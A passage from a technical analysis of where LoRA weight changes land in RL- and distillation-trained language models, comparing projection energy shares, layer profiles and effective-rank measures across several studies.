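Deng's second model, Qwen3-4B, does separate them. Its q_proj has 2,560 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and its o_proj has the reverse. The two matrices have the same number of weights, so weight count predicts equal norms. Output width predicts an o_proj norm √(2560/4096) = 0.79 times that of q_proj. Deng measured 0.558 for o_proj and 0.668 for q_proj, a ratio of 0.84, which is much closer to the width prediction.

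In Deng's comparison, the change in o_proj is relatively larger in Llama than in Qwen. Based on the shapes of the projections alone, the ratio of o_proj to q_proj should rise from 0.79 in Qwen to 1.00 in Llama, and the measured ratio rises from 0.84 to 1.00. This leaves very little for post-training to explain, though Deng describes the difference as a migration from q_proj towards o_proj and takes it as support for a theory that Llama's heavier post-training affects how adapters store user memory.

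Tang and Yang also report norms by projection for Qwen3-4B, using adapters that include the MLP. These figures come from an offline variant of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's demonstrations instead of its own answers, whereas their study is mainly about on-policy distillation. The offline variant minimizes forward KL, which penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and it uses no reward.

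The norms below are for a student learning new made-up facts. Squaring them gives the energy shares.

| Projection | Norm | Energy share | Expected from output width | Expected from number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate_proj | 1.76 | 38.0% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| up_proj | 1.61 | 31.8% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| down_proj | 0.81 | 8.0% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| q_proj | 0.95 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| o_proj | 0.74 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
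| k_proj | 0.45 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| v_proj | 0.40 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.6% |

The clearest evidence comes from down_proj, which has the same number of weights as gate_proj and up_proj but barely a quarter as many outputs. Its 8.0% share is close to the width prediction and far from the 24.7% predicted from the number of weights. The training also roughly satisfied the assumptions. Each adapter was fresh, and the optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam. Under Tang and Yang's schedule, the most an entry of A could move ranged from about a quarter of its typical starting size in gate_proj to about half in down_proj.

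A small share for down_proj is therefore normal in LoRA training, but the large share for gate_proj in the chess run still has to be explained. Tang and Yang's factual student has 1.2 times as much energy in gate_proj as in up_proj, whereas the chess model has 3.0 times as much. In their student that learned to evaluate branching calculations, gate_proj had about 29% of the energy, slightly less than its width predicts. The two students had the same base model and training recipe, so the nine-point difference in their gate_proj shares may come from what each was learning, though with one run of each it could also be partly chance.

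### How the unit changes the ranking

Energy shares show where most of the total change is, but they are less suitable for finding which matrix changed most for its size. Many studies instead measure relative change, which is the norm of a weight difference divided by the norm of the original matrix.

Kshirsagar doesn't report the norms of the original matrices, so relative changes can't be calculated from his results. Dividing the energy by the number of weights and taking the square root gives a rough substitute: the typical distance one weight moved. The values below are scaled so that 1.00 is the typical distance over all the adapted weights.

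| Projection | Rank by energy | Typical change per weight | Rank by change per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate_proj | 1 | 1.45 | 1 |
| up_proj | 2 | 0.83 | 4 |
| down_proj | 3 | 0.64 | 7 |
| q_proj | 4 | 0.98 | 2 |
| o_proj | 5 | 0.72 | 6 |
| k_proj | 6 | 0.91 | 3 |
| v_proj | 7 | 0.75 | 5 |

The three MLP projections rank highest by energy. Per weight, q_proj and k_proj rank above up_proj, and down_proj is last. One could therefore conclude from the same adapter that RL mostly changed the MLP, or that it changed q_proj and k_proj more than most of the MLP. Only gate_proj is near the top of both rankings.

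The unit also matters when comparing studies. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports relative changes for two runs, and in both the change is larger in the attention projections than in the MLP projections.

| Run | Attention | MLP | MLP ÷ attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, LoRA, step 100 | 0.000168 | 0.000146 | 0.87 |
| 14B model, all weights trained, step 200 | 0.001140 | 0.001063 | 0.93 |

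Each figure appears to be the norm of a group's change divided by the norm of its original weights, which is how Verma defines the change in the whole model. His whole-model figures are 0.000145% and 0.001010%. The percent signs are probably a mistake. The MLP makes up most of the model, so the whole model's relative change can't be a hundred times smaller than the MLP's.

On that reading, Verma's results are consistent with the MLP having a large share of the energy. The MLP of Qwen3-32B has about 4.2 times as many weights as its attention matrices. If the original weights are of similar typical size in both, the MLP has 4.2 × 0.87² ≈ 3.1 times the energy of attention, or about 76% of the total, even though attention had the larger relative change. The same estimate for the 14B run gives about 79%.

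The runs still disagree slightly after this conversion. Under the same assumption about original weights, the MLP's relative change is about 1.2 times that of attention in the chess run, but 0.87 and 0.93 times in Verma's runs. The difference again comes from gate_proj. Without gate_proj, the chess ratio is also 0.87, but the exact match is a coincidence because Verma's figures include that projection.

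LoRA itself could cause some of attention's lead in the 32B run. If that run used fresh adapters on all seven projections, the width baseline predicts an MLP-to-attention ratio of 0.94 regardless of what the model learns. This is because attention has more outputs relative to its number of weights, mainly because down_proj adds many weights to the MLP but few outputs. A lead of a few percent for attention in a LoRA run is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself changes attention more than the MLP.

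A comparison of MLP and attention also leaves out changes to the input and output vocabulary tables. In Verma's runs, training all the weights changed the table that turns tokens into vectors by a relative 0.000263, and the output matrix that turns the final hidden state into token probabilities by 0.000456. The LoRA run changed neither, because they had no adapters. Percentages of energy in LoRA studies are always shares of the change in the adapted matrices, so the 86.2% in the chess study doesn't measure how much a full-parameter run would have changed the vocabulary tables.

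### Counts of changed weights and the effect of training time

A third option is to count the weights that changed. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 3 to 24 billion parameters from four families and found that reinforcement learning (RL) changed about 5% of the parameters. Mid-training, an additional stage before RL that used about 27 billion tokens of selected text, changed more than 90%.

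A count like this doesn't measure how far each weight moved. If 1% of the weights in one matrix move by 0.01, and every weight in a second matrix of the same size moves by 0.0005, the second has a hundred times as many changed weights but only a quarter of the energy. If a study ranks attention above the MLP by the fraction of weights changed, the sizes of the changes are needed to convert its ranking before comparing it with Kshirsagar's energy shares.

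In *PRISM*, Runwal and colleagues found that most of the weight change in RL came within the first 200 to 400 steps. The chess run's RL stage lasted 150 steps. If it followed the same pattern, the two checkpoints Kshirsagar compared both come from the period of fastest change, and the shares at step 150 may differ from those of a longer run. Calculating the energy shares for the adapters from steps 100 and 125 would show whether gate_proj's share was still growing when training stopped.

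The same study also suggests that the location of weight changes alone does not show how much RL improved a model. RL produced very similar patterns of weight change whether or not the model had gone through mid-training, but it improved reasoning far more in the models that had. In most of the base models without mid-training, scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, stayed near zero after RL.

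### Possible reasons for the large change in gate_proj

Any explanation has to account for why gate_proj has three times the energy of up_proj. Both matrices have the same shape and inputs, so neither size baseline predicts a difference. Tang and Yang's results also make it unlikely that LoRA training always favours gate_proj this strongly, although their students learned without a reward and started with fresh adapters. Kshirsagar doesn't test any explanation, but the arithmetic of training rules some out.

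The Stage-2 adapter could explain the excess energy in gate_proj. If imitation training had made the rows of A in gate_proj 1.7 times as long as those in up_proj, equally large steps in B would produce about three times the energy. The excess would then come from the earlier imitation stages rather than from RL. Anyone with the Stage-2 adapter could check this by comparing the sizes of its factors across projections. A cleaner test would be to merge the Stage-2 adapter into the base weights and repeat the RL stage with a fresh one, as Tang and Yang did between their stages.

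Kshirsagar publishes energy shares by projection only for Rung-3. Shares for the other RL stage, from SFT to Rung-1, would also help, because there the model reasons in words. If Rung-1 showed a similar excess, latent thoughts could be ruled out as the cause. The excess could still have an inherited cause, because both stages started from trained adapters with a common SFT ancestor.

Another candidate is the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change each weight. Write g for one entry of the gate_proj output, u for the matching entry of the up_proj output, and δ for the gradient at their product after SiLU. Then

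gradient at g = δ × u × SiLU′(g)

gradient at u = δ × SiLU(g)

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. At g = 0, SiLU is zero and its slope is 0.5, so for u = 2 the gradient at g is δ while the gradient at u is zero. At g = 5, the gradient at g is about 2.1δ and the gradient at u about 5.0δ. Which projection receives the larger signal therefore depends on the token and on the entry.

Larger gradients alone wouldn't explain why gate_proj changes more than up_proj, because Adam rescales them. More consistent gradients could explain it, since Adam doesn't remove differences in consistency. Over the chess study's 150 steps, an entry of B or A that Adam updated in a random direction at each step would typically move about a twelfth as far as one it always updated in the same direction. The norm of the change in gate_proj is only about 1.7 times that in up_proj, so a moderately more consistent gradient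 would be enough. Recording the gradients during training would test this directly.

The large change in gate_proj may also be due to its function, which is to turn MLP entries up or down for each token. The chess model learned to follow the rules more often, not to play better. Perhaps this only required rescaling existing entries in certain positions, with little change to what those entries add to the hidden state. That would also fit the ordinary change in down_proj. This is only a guess, and one could invent a similar explanation for almost any other projection.

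A large change in gate_proj may also affect the model less than its energy suggests. Suppose an entry of its output moves from −5 to −4 while the matching up_proj entry is 2. The product after SiLU goes from −0.07 to −0.14, so the MLP's output hardly changes. If the gate_proj entry moves from 4 to 5, the product rises from 7.9 to 9.9. The weight changes behind these two movements add equally to the energy. Some of the energy in gate_proj could therefore come from drift that barely affects the model's answers and that the penalty for departing from the reference model would hardly restrain.

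Adding only the gate_proj differences to Stage-2 would help distinguish these possibilities. The false checkmates should mostly disappear if gate_proj produces the improvement, and remain if its excess is largely drift.

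## How the change is spread over the layers

The energy shares for each projection type combine all 40 layers, so they don't show whether the RL stage changed some depths more than others. Every layer of Qwen3-14B has the same seven matrix shapes, so both size baselines predict 2.5% of the energy in each layer. Adam's rescaling of the gradients also favours an even spread. Training would therefore produce a fairly even profile by default, so such a profile wouldn't show that every layer matters equally to the new behaviour.

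### The chess model's layers

For each layer, numbered 0 to 39, Kshirsagar adds up the norms of the seven weight differences. His figures for the RL stage from Stage-2 to Rung-3 are below, with the layers grouped in tens.

| Layers | Sum of norms | Share of the sum | Smallest layer total | Largest layer total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.857 | 22.3% | 0.0733 (layer 9) | 0.1002 (layer 6) |
| 10–19 | 0.870 | 22.6% | 0.0741 (layer 10) | 0.1200 (layer 19) |
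| 20–29 | 1.010 | 26.3% | 0.0954 (layer 20) | 0.1143 (layer 28) |
| 30–39 | 1.105 | 28.8% | 0.1021 (layer 31) | 0.1305 (layer 38) |

The largest total, in layer 38, is only 1.8 times the smallest, in layer 9. The totals don't rise steadily with depth. Layers 1 and 6 have larger totals than any other layer before layer 19, and the lowest totals are in layers 8 to 11. These numbers fit Kshirsagar's description of the layers as broadly comparable, with a mild upward drift in the deepest third.

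These are sums of norms, however, while his shares by projection are sums of energies, and the two can rank layers differently. Suppose one layer has seven weight differences with a norm of 0.0143 each, and another has one with a norm of 0.04 and six with a norm of 0.01. The norms sum to about 0.1 in both layers, but the energies sum to 0.0014 in the first and 0.0022 in the second. A sum of norms therefore doesn't show whether a layer's change is mostly in one matrix.

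The layer totals also make the layers look more alike than their energies would. Squaring each total roughly converts it to an energy and raises the share of the last ten layers from 29% to 33%. The conversion is only rough because it assumes that every layer divides its change between the seven projections in the same proportions, and the list of the ten largest slots shows that they don't.

That list includes the gate_proj norms of nine layers. Subtracting each from its layer total leaves the sum for the other six projections.

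| Layer | All seven | gate_proj | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0972 | 0.0388 | 0.0584 |
| 7 | 0.0910 | 0.0402 | 0.0508 |
| 23 | 0.0999 | 0.0388 | 0.0611 |
| 24 | 0.0994 | 0.0376 | 0.0618 |
| 25 | 0.0985 | 0.0381 | 0.0604 |
| 27 | 0.1045 | 0.0393 | 0.0652 |
| 28 | 0.1143 | 0.0410 | 0.0733 |
| 37 | 0.1146 | 0.0387 | 0.0759 |
| 38 | 0.1305 | 0.0393 | 0.0912 |

In these layers the gate_proj norm has no trend with depth, and it is larger in layer 7 than in layer 38. The rise comes from the other six projections. The gate_proj norms fall in a narrow range partly because the list contains only the largest ones. But layer 39 fits the pattern too. Its gate_proj isn't on the list, so its norm is at most 0.0376, and the other six projections contribute at least 0.079 of the layer's total of 0.1166.

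The upward drift in the late layers therefore comes mostly from projections other than gate_proj. Because gate_proj has 56.5% of the energy and changed by similar amounts at many depths, the last ten layers probably have less than the 33% of the energy estimated by the rough conversion.

### The exception in layer 19

Layer 19 has a total of 0.1200, compared with 0.0927 and 0.0954 for its neighbours. Its down_proj has the largest norm in the adapter, 0.0437, which is surprising because all 40 down_proj matrices have only 10.9% of the adapter's energy. Kshirsagar doesn't calculate layer 19's share of that 10.9%, but his published figures are enough to put limits on it.

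No gate_proj slot has a norm above 0.0410, so the energy of all 40 is at most

40 × 0.0410² = 0.067

This is 56.5% of the total, so the whole adapter has an energy of at most 0.119, and the down_proj matrices have at most 10.9% of that, or 0.013. The down_proj in layer 19 has an energy of 0.0437² = 0.0019, which is at least 15% of all down_proj energy, compared with 2.5% if the energy were spread evenly across layers. Using the nine known gate_proj norms, and 0.0376 as the limit for the other 31, lowers the maximum total energy to 0.102 and raises layer 19's minimum share of down_proj energy to 17%.

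The layer totals also give an upper limit. They add up to 3.84, and for a fixed sum of norms the energy is smallest when the norms are equal. Writing E for the total energy, the norms of a projection type with energy share p can add up to at most √(40pE). Adding this up over the seven types gives

3.84 ≤ √(40E) × (√0.565 + √0.187 + √0.109 + √0.076 + √0.041 + √0.013 + √0.009)

The square roots in parentheses add up to 2.20, so E is at least 0.076. The down_proj in layer 19 therefore holds at most 23% of the total down_proj energy.

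The norm of layer 19's down_proj difference is about three times the typical norm of the other 39, which is between 0.013 and 0.015. If its norm were typical, layer 19's total would be about 0.09, close to the totals of the neighbouring layers. This matrix therefore explains the whole peak in the layer totals. Layer 19 also has the highest total in the RL stage that produced Rung-1.

By the same limits, this slot holds 1.9% to 2.5% of the whole adapter's energy, nearly as much as an average layer holds in all seven of its matrices. About 98% of the energy is still elsewhere. The chess model's RL stage changed every layer, with one unusually large change in the middle.

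### How the pattern varies with task and model

One chess run isn't enough to tell whether this evenness is typical of GRPO. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with LoRA on three models: a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia's Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. They trained each model separately on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and programming (OpenCoder), with two random seeds. They plotted the relative change in every module of every layer on a heat map.

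The changes were uneven across layers and projections, and the pattern depended on both the task and the model. Training on GSM8K changed the weights much more than training on ARC-Challenge or OpenCoder, where the changes were more localized. In the 1.5B model, the large GSM8K changes covered several projection types and many layers. DeepSeek-7B changed more moderately, while Nemotron had the widest range of values. Ghosh and colleagues used these weight differences, together with measurements of how far the hidden states moved, to decide to train only the first two and last two layers in some later runs.

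Relative change, which is the norm of a layer's weight difference divided by the norm of its original weights, can vary across layers differently from the norms in the chess table. If two layers have weight differences with the same norm, but the original weights in one have half the norm of those in the other, that layer has twice the relative change.

The difference between tasks is also partly due to the training settings:

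| Setting | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted projections | all seven | all seven | q, k, v and o only |
| Rank | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| LoRA scale (α/r) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The OpenCoder runs had no adapters on the MLP, so they couldn't change it. Their attention changes should also be smaller for reasons unrelated to programming. Under the width baseline, the norm for a fresh adapter is proportional to the scale, the square root of the rank and the distance each entry of B moves. With the same number of steps and equally consistent gradients, the GSM8K settings would produce norms 2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times as large as the OpenCoder settings.

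GSM8K and ARC-Challenge make a fairer comparison, since their LoRA settings and learning rate were the same. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was slightly weaker for ARC-Challenge, which should have allowed more change. But GSM8K's training set is several times larger, so two passes through it give many more update steps. GSM8K's larger weight changes could therefore result from longer training as well as from the mathematics.

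A small change may also look more localized than it is. If a heat map uses the same colour scale for all tasks, only the strongest slots stand out for a task whose overall change is small. Dividing each layer's energy by the run's total would show how the change is spread over the layers, regardless of its size.

The adapters covered only the projections, so training left the normalization parameters frozen. The small change in those parameters therefore isn't a finding about GRPO.

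### A case where the early layers stand out

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found a much more uneven pattern after supervised LoRA training. Instruction tuning had made their model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, much less likely to reproduce books word for word. They trained it to continue a text from its opening, using 1,000 passages from 43 Project Gutenberg books. This partly restored its recall of other books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which it had barely reproduced before.

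The adapters had rank 16 and covered all seven projections in each of 80 layers, 560 in total. Ma and colleagues reconstructed each weight difference and divided every entry by the original weight in the same position. About 14% of the weights changed by more than 1% of their original size, and only about 0.15% changed by more than 100%. These large changes were heavily concentrated in the earliest layers, in both attention and the MLP. In those layers, the fraction of weights with large changes was about seven times higher in attention than in the MLP.

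The two studies measure different things, so this result need not conflict with the chess model's even profile. Suppose a matrix row has two weights, 1 and 0.001, and training adds 0.002 to each. The first weight changes by 0.2% and the second by 200%, so only the second counts as a large change. But both changes contribute equally to the energy, and they affect the output equally when their inputs are the same size.

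The early layers of the Llama model could therefore stand out because training moved their weights further, or because more of their original weights were close to zero. Ma and colleagues argue for measuring relative changes because a small update can have a large effect on a tiny weight. Such an update is large relative to the weight, but it changes the matrix's output for an input x by ΔW x, which doesn't depend on the original weights. Adding up the energy in each of the 80 layers would show which explanation is right.

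Comparing the Llama and chess runs wouldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, even with a common measure. The runs differ in model, task and training data, and the Llama run's learning rate was 100 times higher. The comparison does show that LoRA can change the layers unevenly on at least one measure.

### Changed weights and changed activations

Weights and activations can change most in different layers. Activations are the numbers a model computes for a particular input, such as the hidden state after each layer. Ghosh and colleagues measure the two changes separately. For activations, they run the same prompts through the model before and after GRPO, then divide the norm of the difference in the hidden states by the norm of the original hidden states.

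The two measurements can diverge because later layers work on the output of earlier ones. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a shift that begins in layer 5 remains unless a later layer cancels it. A later layer can also amplify the shift.

Activations can change most in a layer whose weights did not change. Suppose, in a simplified model without normalization, that a small weight change in an early layer shifts a hidden state of length 10 by 0.1. In a later layer with unchanged weights, gate_proj responds strongly to that shift, and one of its outputs moves from −1 to 1. If the matching up_proj output stays at 2, its product with the SiLU of the gate_proj output rises from −0.54 to 1.46. Multiplying this product by a down_proj column of length 1 shifts the hidden state by a further 2, twenty times the original shift.

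Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied activations in small models trained with GRPO to play Tic-Tac-Toe. Their clearest results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. They recorded its hidden states at the end of the prompt for all 5,478 board positions, extracted features from them and projected the features onto two dimensions. They used the F-statistic to measure how well the main axis separated positions by properties such as whose turn it was. The F-statistic is higher when groups are far apart relative to the variation within each group.

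The largest reorganization during training was around layer 12, where the F-statistic for player turn fell from 5,285 to 316 and the F-statistic for game stage rose from 274 to 2,330. Early and late layers changed comparatively little.

Some of this pattern may come from the projection method, t-SNE, which can distort distances. In the trained model, the F-statistic for game stage is 2,330 at layer 12, 412 at layer 13 and 1,278 at layer 14. Hidden states at neighbouring layers usually differ only by what one layer adds, so jumps this large are unlikely to reflect real changes in the information they contain. Simple classifiers could identify both the turn and the stage perfectly from the hidden states before and after training, so the information was already present and RL changed how prominent it was.

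The model also chose its move after the middle layers. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and replaced the hidden state for one board with the hidden state for the other. With the replacement at layer 25, the model gave the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without it. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 didn't affect the model's behaviour.

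They don't report weight differences, so their results can't show whether the weights around layer 12 changed more than the rest. The reorganization there could come from changes in layer 12 itself or from small changes in the layers before it.

In the chess model, weight changes in the last layers can also affect the first layers through the latent thoughts. For example, a change in layer 38 can alter what layer 0 receives at the next position. Kshirsagar measured these thoughts on 100 boards before and after the RL stage. At both checkpoints, the thoughts for different boards had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means the same direction. RL therefore left the thoughts almost identical from board to board, even though it changed the weights in every layer. It could still have shifted all the thoughts in a common direction, but detecting that would require comparing each thought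 at Stage-2 with the same thought at Rung-3.

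## How many directions carry the change within one matrix

Weight differences in two slots can have the same norm but be spread over very different numbers of singular directions. If all the energy of a difference lies in one direction, then ΔW = σ u vᵀ, where σ is the singular value and u and v are unit vectors. For an input x, this change adds the fixed vector u to the matrix's original output, scaled by σ(vᵀx), where vᵀx measures how far x points along v. With 30 equally strong directions, the change adds 30 fixed vectors, each scaled by a different measurement of x. A change with few directions is therefore easier to inspect, even if it alters many individual weights.

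### Two formulas for the effective rank

Let p₁, p₂, … be the energy shares of the singular directions, that is, each squared singular value divided by the sum of them all. Researchers use two formulas to turn these shares into a count. The participation ratio is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

and the entropy formula, with natural logarithms, is

exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

Both equal 1 when one direction has all the energy, and n when n directions have equal shares. In between they differ. The small LoRA example used earlier had shares of 87.3% and 12.7%, which give

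1 / (0.873² + 0.127²) = 1 / 0.778 ≈ 1.29

exp(0.119 + 0.262) ≈ 1.46

The entropy formula always gives a number at least as high as the participation ratio, which squares each direction's share of the energy and so counts small shares very little. The gap is larger when there is one strong direction and many weak ones. For example, if one direction has 70% of the energy and 30 others have 1% each, the participation ratio is 2.0 and the entropy formula gives 5.1.

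Kshirsagar uses the participation ratio and Liu and colleagues use the entropy formula, so their values aren't directly comparable. The name a paper uses doesn't always match the formula, either. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) write out the entropy formula but call it the participation ratio.

### The chess model's singular values

Across the 280 slots of the chess adapter, the participation ratio has a mean of 2.5, a median of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The highest value is 8.2, out of a possible 32.

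These are the ten slots with the largest norms:

| Slot | Energy in the top direction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| layer 19 down_proj | 89.2% | 1.25 |
| layer 28 gate_proj | 74.0% | 1.63 |
| layer 7 gate_proj | 84.6% | 1.35 |
| layer 38 gate_proj | 73.1% | 1.66 |
| layer 27 gate_proj | 73.3% | 1.65 |
| layer 1 gate_proj | 85.3% | 1.33 |
| layer 23 gate_proj | 81.1% | 1.45 |
| layer 37 gate_proj | 77.9% | 1.53 |
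| layer 25 gate_proj | 80.0% | 1.47 |
| layer 24 gate_proj | 80.0% | 1.47 |

Layer 19's figure of 89% is well above the largest share in a typical slot. At the median effective rank of 2.2, the squared shares add up to 1/2.2 = 0.45, which puts the largest share between 45% and 67%. It is at least 45% because the sum is also an average of the shares, weighted by the shares themselves, and at most √0.45 = 67% because its square can't exceed the sum.

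For the gate_proj slots in the table, the two columns can also be used to estimate the second direction's share of the energy. In layer 28, the squared shares add up to 1/1.63 = 0.613. The top direction contributes 0.74² = 0.548, which leaves about 0.066. A second direction holding all of the remaining 26% of the energy would contribute 0.26² = 0.068, so the second direction must hold nearly all of that 26%. The same calculation shows that two directions hold at least 96% of the energy in each of the nine gate_proj slots. In these layers, nearly all of the RL stage's change to gate_proj consists of computing two numbers from the hidden state and adding two fixed patterns, scaled by those numbers, to the 17,408 gate entries.

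All ten slots have a lower effective rank than the median. Together they hold between 15% and 21% of the adapter's energy, based on limits on the total energy calculated from the layer norms. The mean effective rank of 2.5 gives every slot equal weight, even though a gate_proj slot can have many times the energy of a k_proj slot, so an average weighted by energy might well be lower.

### What an untargeted change would give

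Kshirsagar interprets the low values as a sign of a small number of targeted, coherent adjustments. Judging this interpretation requires knowing what effective rank an untargeted change would have.

The measured effective rank of 2.5 is far below what random changes to B and A would produce. If training moved every entry of both matrices at random, the available directions would get nearly equal shares of the change, because long random vectors are almost perpendicular. The effective rank would then be about 16 if the changes to B dominated, and up to 32 if the changes to B and A mattered equally.

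But training without a useful goal doesn't move the entries independently. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes its output signal multiplied by its input. Suppose two tokens have the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their output signals are unrelated, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum is

[ 10 1 ; 10 −1 ]

and 99% of its energy is in one direction, because the inputs are so similar. More training steps don't necessarily spread the energy out. If each step adds a random output pattern multiplied by the same input direction, the total is the sum of those patterns multiplied by that direction, which still has rank 1. Inputs in the chess model probably do have a lot in common, since every answer follows the same format and the latent thoughts are nearly identical from board to board.

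The Stage-2 adapter could also lower the effective rank. If A changes at random, the product B_old ΔA has roughly the same energy shares as B_old. So if imitation training left B_old with a few dominant directions, even noise in A would produce a change concentrated in a few directions. The same is true of random changes in B when A_old is concentrated.

The two arguments show that 16 or 32 is the wrong number to compare the chess model's change with, but the change could still be targeted. The control run with random rewards suggested earlier would give a much better baseline.

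Other RL experiments confirm that a weight change can use few of its available directions and still be useless. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 hard mathematics problems, starting from the base model without SFT. They varied the LoRA rank and the batch size (the number of samples used for each update). The effective ranks below are calculated with the entropy formula.

| LoRA rank | Effective rank, batch 64 | Accuracy, batch 64 | Effective rank, batch 256 | Accuracy, batch 256 |
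|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.7 | 78.1% | 4.0 | 20.3% |
| 64 | 13.8 | 73.1% | 8.9 | 6.0% |
| 256 | 18.0 | 2.3% | 11.3 | 3.5% |

With rank 256 and a batch size of 64, training failed completely, yet the effective rank was only 7% of the maximum. A low effective rank relative to the maximum is therefore weak evidence, especially as the maximum depends on the LoRA rank, which the experimenter chooses. The absolute effective rank doesn't separate good runs from bad ones either. At rank 64, the larger batch produced a more concentrated change and a much worse model, although that run also had only 168 update steps instead of 674.

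High effective ranks aren't a sign of failure, either. Kazakov and Javat also tested DoRA and QuanTA, an adapter that builds its update from a chain of small tensors and isn't limited to low rank. Both produced changes with much higher effective ranks than full-parameter training did. Yet over three random seeds, all three methods averaged 73% to 75% accuracy, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points.

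### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Liu and colleagues measured how the effective rank changes during training to find out which part of RL is responsible. They used eight models: Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Each run started with a fresh rank-16 adapter on every projection and trained on mathematics problems from GSM8K or the harder MATH dataset. The learning rates were 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³. For each model and learning rate, the four methods below used the same problems, batch size and Adam settings.

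| Method | Answers used for training | Weight of an answer with reward r |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | given solutions | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | the model's own, collected beforehand | r (1 if correct, 0 if not) |
| Rejection sampling with mean subtraction | the same collected answers | r minus the group's mean reward |
| GRPO | the model's own, sampled during training | r minus the group's mean reward, with clipping |

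With GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. With SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ it began to rise after about 25 steps. Plain rejection sampling behaved like SFT, and rejection sampling with mean subtraction behaved like GRPO. The two versions of rejection sampling used identical answers, so the difference comes from subtracting the group mean, not from who wrote the answers or from sampling them during training. The pattern was similar on both datasets and when Liu and colleagues initialized A to zero and B randomly instead of the reverse.

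Subtracting the mean does two things, though. If three of four answers to a problem are correct, plain rejection sampling gives the four answers weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0. After subtraction, the weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. These add up to zero, so any part of the update that all four answers share cancels out. But the model also learns from the wrong answer, which plain rejection sampling ignores. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the cancellation and how much from the negative weight. Giving correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a fixed −0.2, without making each problem's weights add up to zero, would help to separate the two.

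A falling effective rank doesn't mean that GRPO is working. In a separate comparison of optimizers, Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with Adam at the same four learning rates. Qwen2.5-3B solved 82.8% of the GSM8K test problems at the lowest rate and 83.9% at the next, but 1.0% at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and none at 5 × 10⁻³. The effective rank falls at all four rates, whether GRPO helps the model or ruins it.

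Kshirsagar used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the chess model's RL stage, which is lower than any rate Liu and colleagues tried. At their lowest rate, the effective rank fell under SFT too. Either kind of training would likely produce a concentrated change at such a small learning rate, so the chess model's low values aren't specific to RL.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether spreading each update more evenly across directions helps. They made all the singular values of each Adam update to B equal while keeping the update's norm the same. This raised GRPO's accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 42.4% to 46.0%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 0.8 points. Most of the other gains were small. If GRPO worked because each update was concentrated in a few directions, spreading the updates out should have lowered its accuracy.

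### Why subtracting the mean might concentrate the change

To explain the result, Liu and colleagues analyse a model far simpler than a transformer. It has one weight matrix W = W₀ + BA, and its prediction for an input x is

f(x) = (‖Wᵀx‖² − ‖W‖²) / √2

so it depends on how strongly x responds to the directions in W. A teacher model, whose weights differ slightly from W₀, provides the correct answers. Part of that difference lies along directions that W₀ already uses, and part lies along new ones.

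Each pair of inputs represents two answers to the same prompt. They are similar along the old directions, since the answers share a prompt and background knowledge. They tend to be opposite along the new directions, where the answers differ. They are independent along a large number of irrelevant directions.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the prediction errors on a pair of answers. Training without mean subtraction minimizes (e₁² + e₂²)/4. Mean subtraction first removes the pair's mean error from each, so the loss becomes (e₁ − e₂)²/8. This mostly cancels errors that both answers share and mostly keeps errors that distinguish them. For errors of 3 and 1, subtraction reduces the loss from 2.5 to 0.5, but for errors of 3 and −1, the loss falls only from 2.5 to 2. In one example that satisfies the conditions of the proof, subtraction keeps 20% of the error energy along old directions and 70% of the error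 energy that involves new ones.

The effective rank then depends on the balance between fitting the teacher and gradient noise. Fitting makes the directions that respond most strongly grow fastest, which concentrates the energy. Gradient noise, the variation between one sampled pair and the next, spreads the energy more evenly. The effect of fitting per step is proportional to the learning rate, while the effect of noise is proportional to its square. Without subtraction, the effective rank therefore falls at a low learning rate, where fitting has the larger effect, and rises at a higher one, where noise does.

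Subtraction weakens both the noise and the fitting, but it weakens the noise more, because the differences between paired answers remain and sustain the fitting. The effective rank then falls at both learning rates.

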